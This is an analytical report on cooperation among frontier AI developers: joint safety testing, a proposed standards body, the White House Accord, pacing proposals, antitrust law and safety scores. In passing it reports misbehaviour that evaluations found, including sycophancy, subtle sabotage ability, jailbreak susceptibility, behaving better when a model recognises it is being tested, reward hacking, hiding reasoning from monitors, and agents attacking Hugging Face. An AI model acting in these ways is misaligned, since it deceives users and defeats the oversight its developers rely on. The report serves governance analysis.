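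Anthropic tested models for flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight, among other things. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were as well aligned as its own models or better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* adds that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some "concerning behavior", especially in helping with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that every model except o3 was prone to flattery to some degree. The Claude models were better at subtle sabotage, which is a worrying ability even in a model that is not inclined to use it.

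OpenAI found that the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful. o3 and o4-mini refused less often and got more answers wrong. The Claude models were also worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

The exercise didn't show which company's models were safer, because each company chose its own tests and neither was attempting a like-for-like comparison. The most credible results are those that went against the tester's interest, such as Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's reasoning models did at least as well as its own. The risk was also limited, because the exercise covered only released models and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

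Both companies planned to expand joint testing, iAfrica reported, and Nicholas Carlini, who worked on it at Anthropic, hoped it would become a regular practice. They do not seem to have published a second round. Relations had become strained that summer, when Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of service. Since then, independent evaluators such as METR have taken on more of this work. A competitor's researchers may know better where to look for problems, but a developer risks less by showing an unreleased model to a nonprofit that doesn't build rival products.

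### A private standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

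Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. But most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and a government regulator oversees it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. Unless a law requires membership, a developer that dislikes the authority's decisions could leave.

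Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The three companies could address his objection by giving smaller developers seats on the new body, though each added seat would slow the body's decisions.

Competition law is another obstacle, since a court may see rivals that agree on when to release products as a cartel. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that a bill by two senators would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would help with the kind of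 exchange the Forum already runs, but would do much less for rivals that wanted to agree to hold back their models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The signatories promised four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

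The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table gives the deadlines they agreed, as listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
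| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the audit itself has no deadline. The wording on the board committee is weaker. Companies only "will aim" to have it meet, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one audit was much harder.

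The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. It probably requires little new of Anthropic, which already has METR's embedded evaluators and a board committee on safety and risk. It may require more of SpaceX, where an independent committee would be reviewing the work of a chief executive no one else can remove. By early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the accord's main result was that six rivals, including Musk and the company he had just taken to court, had accepted the same list of duties.

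### Why rivals agreed

Developers didn't need to share a mission to cooperate in these ways. Askell and colleagues' five conditions for cooperation (trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside) explain most of the successes, and the exchange of threat information is the clearest example.

Suppose that a company loses 1 by describing a security flaw to a rival, and that the rival gains 3 by repairing it. The first company also gains 2, because a successful attack on its rival would damage trust in the whole industry. The table shows one company's total.

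| | Rival shares | Rival doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 1 |
| Don't share | 3 | 0 |

Sharing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the company doesn't need to trust its rival or care about the public. If its own gain from the repair were only 0.5, the top row would become 2.5 and −0.5, and the exchange would be a prisoner's dilemma. Companies would then have to deal with each other repeatedly, or exclude members that never contributed, to keep the exchange going. This may be why the Forum's agreement covers severe threats that could hurt every member and leaves out most of what developers know.

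Low exposure also helps to explain the joint tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's publicly available models, and they released their findings on the same day so that neither faced public criticism first. The main condition for agent standards was low advantage, because a company gained nothing by being incompatible. An outside audit of a company's safety work raises rivals' trust, but only if they learn what the auditor found.

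Trust may have grown as the companies worked together. The Forum's founders went from a general mandate in 2023 to an information-sharing agreement in 2025, and by September 2026 three of them were planning a standards body. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that trust could build this way. However, the July 2026 incident at OpenAI gave all of them a new reason to worry, which could explain the timing of the standards plan just as well.

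### How developers' AI systems will bargain

Developers might also need to cooperate on how their AI systems will deal with one another. Future systems may negotiate for companies or governments over contracts, territory or weapons. Torges wrote *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering. In it, Torges warns that such negotiations could fail catastrophically even if every system does what its developer wants. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe.

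Suppose systems A and B can make one of two agreements. The first gives A 6 and B 2, for a larger total. The second gives each 3. If they don't settle on the same agreement, both get nothing.

| | B insists on the larger total | B insists on the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on the larger total | A gets 6, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| A insists on the equal split | Both get 0 | Both get 3 |

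If A's developer trained A to seek the largest total and B's developer trained B to seek equality, both systems end up with nothing. B would do better to accept 2, but a system that accepts any offer is easy to exploit, so B's developer may have committed it to refusing unfair offers. B might also have learned this commitment by imitating people.

Even without fixed commitments, the systems can fail to agree if each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. In the one stable outcome where both choose at random, A insists on the option with the larger total 60% of the time and B goes along with it a third of the time, so they agree in only 47% of cases. On average A gets 2 and B gets 1.2, so each does worse than it would have under the agreement it likes less.

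Human societies also differ in what they consider a fair offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while those of Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%. Separately trained AI systems might differ similarly. They might also disagree about whether a threat is a bluff, which can turn a negotiation into a fight that neither side wanted.

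Torges argues that developers can't rely on more capable systems to solve the problem for them. The systems would first have to agree on a rule for bargaining, and each possible rule favours one of them, so they would face the same problem again. Some may be reasonable enough to work out a fair rule together, but training is not guaranteed to produce such systems.

Today's developers have an advantage because they don't know which rule will favour them. If each thinks its system is equally likely to be in A's position or B's, the larger total is worth 4 on average to each developer and the equal split is worth 3, so both prefer the larger total. A developer would prefer it with any chance above one in four of being in A's position. Once the systems exist and one is clearly stronger, this agreement may no longer be possible.

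Torges describes two kinds of agreement. Developers could keep separate systems but make them compatible, for instance by using the same training environments for negotiation or the same written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. Or they could build one system together, which would remove the need for separate systems to bargain. Torges thinks the joint system would probably be better for the world, particularly in a close race, but that companies may prefer compatible systems because merging two organisations is difficult. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause attempts something like the joint system.

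Developers would mostly keep to an agreement on compatible systems, since a developer that broke it would harm its own system too. But a developer that releases new versions every few months might hold out for a rule that suits it better and accept some failed negotiations in the meantime.

Frontier developers don't seem to have made any agreement of this kind. The Model Context Protocol governs how agents connect to software and doesn't cover which deals they should accept. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models individually, but didn't test how the models would negotiate with each other. Torges suggests tournaments in which different developers' systems bargain with one another before release. Another possibility is to require each new system to pass tests against the existing ones, so that later developers adapt to the first. But that would give every developer a reason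 to release early and make its rivals adapt.

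## Agreements to slow development

Frontier developers have exchanged threat reports, tested one another's models and agreed to hire auditors, but none of this limits how capable their next models may be. During 2026, several of their leaders said they would welcome such a limit if it applied to their competitors too. By early December they had two detailed proposals but had not reached an agreement.

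### What counts as a pacing agreement

In September, Amodei called for pacing, by which he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He said he did not mean halting training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a chosen level of capability arrive in a given country or worldwide. In a pacing agreement, developers or governments accept such limits because others accept them too.

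A pause goes further than a pacing agreement by stopping development. Common Dreams describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban superintelligence. A unilateral delay, such as Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, does not bind other developers. A cartel is harder to distinguish from a pacing agreement because its members also agree to produce less, but they do so to keep prices high and maintain the restriction as long as it is profitable. Under a pacing agreement, a developer should be able to end the restriction by showing that its safeguards work. Otherwise, outsiders would have little reason to believe the agreement was about safety.

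### From June to November 2026

In June, Anthropic said it would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two reasons: the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and AI able to build its own successors might make it harder for people to stay in control. Anthropic planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rivals, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That month, OpenAI's position was that governments had to decide the rules. Neither position required the company to slow down first.

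In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge can help in an assurance game, where each player holds back only if it expects the others to.

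According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki wrote in early September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development on 12 September. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the newsletter writer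 Michael Parekh (2026) recalls that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

The three men had agreed to rather different things, since each had a different safety measure in mind. It was also easy to agree because Amodei had not yet specified a number for any limit.

### The two November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI each said more about what they wanted. The table compares their proposals.

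| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How soon a much stronger model may help build its successor; training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Measure | A wait of 60 to 90 days; capability thresholds set by an agency | Perplexity alongside other evaluations |
| Enforcer | Government, helped by licensed testers and embedded evaluators | None named; developers would hold to common standards |
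| Duty on a developer that does not agree | The law would bind it anyway if it were at or near the frontier | None |

The proposals differ most in who would enforce them. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, Amodei welcomed voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord but argued that a single company abandoning its commitments could endanger the public. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz quotes him as also wanting companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they have followed every rule. OpenAI wants standards that don't put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but it did not explain what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

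Amodei compares his proposed wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs some of the particles that keep the reaction going. Suppose the next model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and a newly trained model doubles that speed. Without a wait, the work takes 6 months. With a wait of 90 days, the team does 3 months of work at the old speed and the remaining 9 months of work in 4.5, so the next model arrives after 7.5 months. The wait has delayed it by a month and a half. In general, if a new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* delays the next model by

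*w*(1 − 1/*k*),

as long as the work outlasts the wait. When *k* is 2, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted costs one week. When *k* is 10, a 90-day wait costs 81 days. The rule is therefore weak today and would become stronger if AI began to speed up research dramatically, which is the danger it is meant for. A regulator could also lengthen it, since Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants a qualified agency to have that power.

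Critics think this is still far too fast. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing Amodei proposed would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". In September the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Both criticisms apply less to Amodei's capability thresholds, which could block a model, but Amodei has not said where the thresholds should be.

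OpenAI's proposal, which Pachocki had outlined earlier in November, also sets no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. OpenAI did say that before passing the first threshold, a developer should have to show that people can still monitor its models. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

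### What perplexity measures

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a test text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, also called loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.83, so the model was about as unsure as somebody choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of these four tokens 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

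OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities for the company's models on its own internal code. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
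| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki favors a limit on perplexity because nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them, and the next dangerous skill may be one that nobody is testing for. A perplexity limit would instead restrict models' general ability. It would also apply whether people or AI systems did the research, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

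He acknowledges several weaknesses in basing limits on perplexity. Developers test their models on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and it doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. Some text is unpredictable, so scores have a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, small improvements in the score would mean larger jumps in ability, so successive limits would have to get closer together.

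Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model treats a word as two tokens and gives each 50%, and another treats it as one token and gives it 25%, they have predicted the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, and an evaluator could test every developer's models on the same secret text. A more serious fault is that perplexity misses the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He still considers the measure highly useful and thanked OpenAI for publishing it.

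### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best evidence came from comparing OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability in finished models. The table uses numbers from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

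| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, had greatly improved the reasoning models while hardly changing their loss. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 at nearly identical losses. These results show that a limit on perplexity alone would not work. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than Kaplan's result suggests.

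Kaplan also worries that developers could game the measure, for instance by choosing training data that makes a strong model look weak on the test text. They might also build smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models showed less misalignment (Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67). However, Kaplan concedes that newer models are better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they recognise that they are being tested.

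Kaplan partly agrees with OpenAI on monitoring. Larger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan thinks that strengthening the separate models that monitor for misbehaviour would still catch specific acts such as escaping a sandbox. He would replace a single loss limit with a score for finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results.

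### Mission, structure or market position

Mission explains little of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals, since both companies promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit. Both changed their plans between June and November without changing their missions. OpenAI first left the rules to governments and later sought common standards among developers, though it still says that society must decide how far AI should exceed people. Anthropic first made a promise that depended on its rivals and later asked for legislation.

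The governance of Anthropic and OpenAI also allows each company to support either proposal. Anthropic's founders can outvote investors who dislike regulation, and OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when making decisions about safety. These arrangements might make both companies more willing to accept limits, but they don't explain why one prefers a waiting period and the other a perplexity score.

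Market position could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI propose different limits. A waiting period would most hurt the developer whose newest models help its research most, and a perplexity limit would most hurt the developer with the strongest pretraining. The public evidence suggests that each company has proposed a limit that would hurt itself. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a waiting period would slow Anthropic down. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, so it might soon reach the perplexity limit it proposed. But Kaplan's objections to a pretraining limit would also suit a company that expected to reach one first. Outsiders can't tell which company that would be, because the two companies' loss curves use different data and units. An evaluator could find out by testing both companies' models on the same text.

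How companies act before a law exists is another test of their motives. Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. It would also have prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. That is nearly the reverse of what Amodei proposed a month later. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, so whether Anthropic supports or opposes a strong bill in 2027 should be good evidence of its motives. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to set a numerical threshold and stop when it got there. If a company still defends its proposal once the proposal starts to favour its rivals, commercial interest is a much less likely explanation.

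### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements among rivals to limit output are a standard example, because scarcity raises prices. Courts normally condemn such agreements without asking whether they had benefits, and customers can sue for three times their losses. An agreement not to train or release a stronger model for a while could count as a limit on output, since it keeps a better product off the market. If customers spent $10 billion a month on existing models and a new one would halve that bill, a three-month delay would cost them $15 billion and expose the developers to claims of $45 billion.

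Good intentions are a poor defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A common safety test that every model must pass is easier to defend than a common release date, because each company can still release its model as soon as it passes.

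The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the antitrust liability of rivals who do research together or set technical standards. Courts must weigh the actual effects of such a venture, and participants who have notified the government owe only the losses they caused, rather than triple that amount. This would help a body that wrote safety standards. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as an agreement to slow development would.

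Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A law that made every developer wait would solve the antitrust problem more simply, because developers could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

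Altman has said that OpenAI needed neither a law nor an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. That is true of anything a company does by itself, and Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one that developers could adopt individually. Companies that behave alike without agreeing to don't break the Sherman Act. However, if rivals discussed a limit and then all announced the same one, a court might well infer an agreement. Altman's approach can probably support common tests and published scores. Binding limits on rivals' research would be much riskier legally without the exemption that Amodei wants.

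### Is the danger shared?

An agreement makes sense only if developers believe that the danger threatens all of them and that going slower would reduce it. Amodei asked every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere. He thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

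Some researchers suspect that the calls for a slowdown are a sales pitch. Anthropic made its June call days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". A sales pitch wouldn't explain why employees of competing firms signed the July statement, or why Anthropic has moved staff from capability teams to safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used its training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the delay was useful.

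Developers who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about how dangerous it is. A company worried about botnets will not accept as long a delay as one worried about human extinction, and each will think the other's terms unreasonable.

### Checking a slowdown

A developer that can't see whether its rivals have slowed has to rely on their word. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's pause in training ends when Anthropic is satisfied, by its own standard. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the remedy.

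Suppose a developer would gain $30 billion by secretly breaking an agreement to slow development and lose $70 billion if caught. Cheating would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below 30%. If evaluators have a 10% chance of noticing a breach each month, they will catch 47% of breaches that last six months and 27% of those that last three. Their checks would therefore deter a six-month secret training run but not a three-month one.

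A waiting period is fairly easy for an evaluator to check, because a company's records should show when its staff began using a new model. The exemption for safety research is harder to check. An evaluator can check a perplexity score only if it knows that the model exists. Limits on computing power are less useful than they once seemed. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, uses that number to define a frontier model, so a limit set at the same level would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

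Amodei thinks limits on computing or on AI-assisted research are easier to evade than tests of how models behave. But Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which would make these tests less reliable too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and where the company's computing power goes. An evaluator who tracked all three would be harder to fool than one who tracked only one, because a company hiding a project would have to misreport how it was using both its computing power and its staff.

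### Who would have to take part

American developers are so close in capability that a company outside an agreement could take the lead during a single delay. Google is an obvious concern because it kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, even though Hassabis had supported the September essay. Amodei's proposed law would cover any American company near the frontier, while OpenAI's standards would apply to Google only if it chose to adopt them.

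An agreement among American developers to slow down would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' worth of progress. Chinese developers would almost close the gap if they kept up their present speed. If they slowed to three-quarters of that speed because they had less to copy, they would gain only three months and still be three to four months behind.

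On this reasoning, ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power or AI-assisted research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models from release would shrink it less, because Chinese developers would get them later. These estimates are rough, and the United States could lose more of its lead than they suggest. Spies can steal unreleased models, and a strong Chinese breakthrough would make the past pattern irrelevant.

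Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and better defences against theft, then use that lead to develop AI more carefully. He also proposes four levels of international agreement. The first would ban dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, and the second would require safety assessments before release. The third would limit AI's ability to improve itself, and the fourth would limit the general pace of development. Each level requires more trust than the one before. Amodei worries that a government could agree and then develop powerful AI in secret. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised, but it places no limits on AI development.

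### Whether governments would allow it

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have followed him. Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. His opposition matters to both companies' plans because he can veto the law Amodei proposes, and his Justice Department could sue developers who made a private agreement to slow development.

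Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 of them in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 40 Republican representatives to reach 290 votes in the House and 11 Republican senators to reach 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks getting the 40 representatives is probably possible, but getting the 11 senators would be pretty hard without watering a bill down.

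Some people who want AI to slow down object to letting the companies arrange it. The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to an industry choosing its own pace. If developers set the limit, they can set it wherever it suits them best, and the people who bear the risk have no say. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that even with a regulator involved, companies might continue as before with "a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, distrusts the regulator instead. He objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

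Karpf's objection supports legislation, while Le Pogam's weighs against giving an agency much discretion. A fixed rule, such as a waiting period written into law, would partly address both objections, since neither companies nor officials could quietly weaken it. But it would also be slower to update as the technology changed.

Wiblin suggests that Congress start with measures that might attract enough Republicans to survive a veto, including protections for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and stronger security for model weights. None of these would slow a developer directly, but whistleblower protections would make any later promise to slow down easier to check, because employees could safely report a secret training run.

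## Whether mission and structure predict conduct

A developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know which rivals will keep their word, and a rival's mission and legal form are among the easiest facts to look up. This section tests the claim that a developer with a public mission and a structure that can restrain its managers behaves more safely and cooperates more than one without them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of such developers. The claim would be weakened if ordinary companies did as well, or if OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned promises as readily as other developers.

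### Safety scores and legal form

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each company's score, from 0 to 4.3, is the average of its six grades.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

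At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

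| Developer | Legal form in mid-2026 | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | 83% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 2.01 | 77% (Google) | 20% |
| Meta | Listed company | 1.32 | 67% | 21% |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | 0.88 | Did not sign | None published |
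| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | 0.87 | Did not sign | None published |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | 0.65 | Did not sign | 16% |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | 0.47 | Did not sign | None published |
| Mistral | For-profit company | 0.33 | Did not sign | None published |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the top two in all three comparisons. The safety index is slightly circular because a company's legal structure is one of its 37 indicators, but this doesn't explain the ranking. Without governance, the average of the published letter grades for the other five areas is 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind and 1.00 for Meta.

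But Google is close behind without any special structure. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points on the White House commitments, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. In the safety index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are 0.27 apart. Companies with ordinary legal forms range from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.01 for Google DeepMind, a sixfold difference that legal form can't explain.

A legal structure meant to restrain a company doesn't guarantee a good score either. Inflection AI was founded as a public benefit corporation, yet it scored only 37% on the White House commitments and published no safety framework after the Seoul summit. Its case is hard to interpret because Microsoft hired away most of its staff in 2024. Even so, Wang and colleagues credited only Inflection and Google with giving their trust and safety teams real authority.

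Membership in the Frontier Model Forum predicts these scores better than legal form does. Its six members, four of them ordinary companies, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. The members are mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents and the most attention from journalists and officials.

The evidence on cooperation supports the claim even less. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only pair known to have published tests of each other's models. But Google and Microsoft founded the Forum with them, Google is helping to plan the new standards body, and Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot study of internal AI agents.

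### Disclosure and behaviour

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its index. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts more evidence for awarding credit. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a careless company from one that discloses little. It also warns that Chinese developers may make few voluntary promises because they take their lead from government rules and standards. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, responded to being ranked last by saying that the framework didn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

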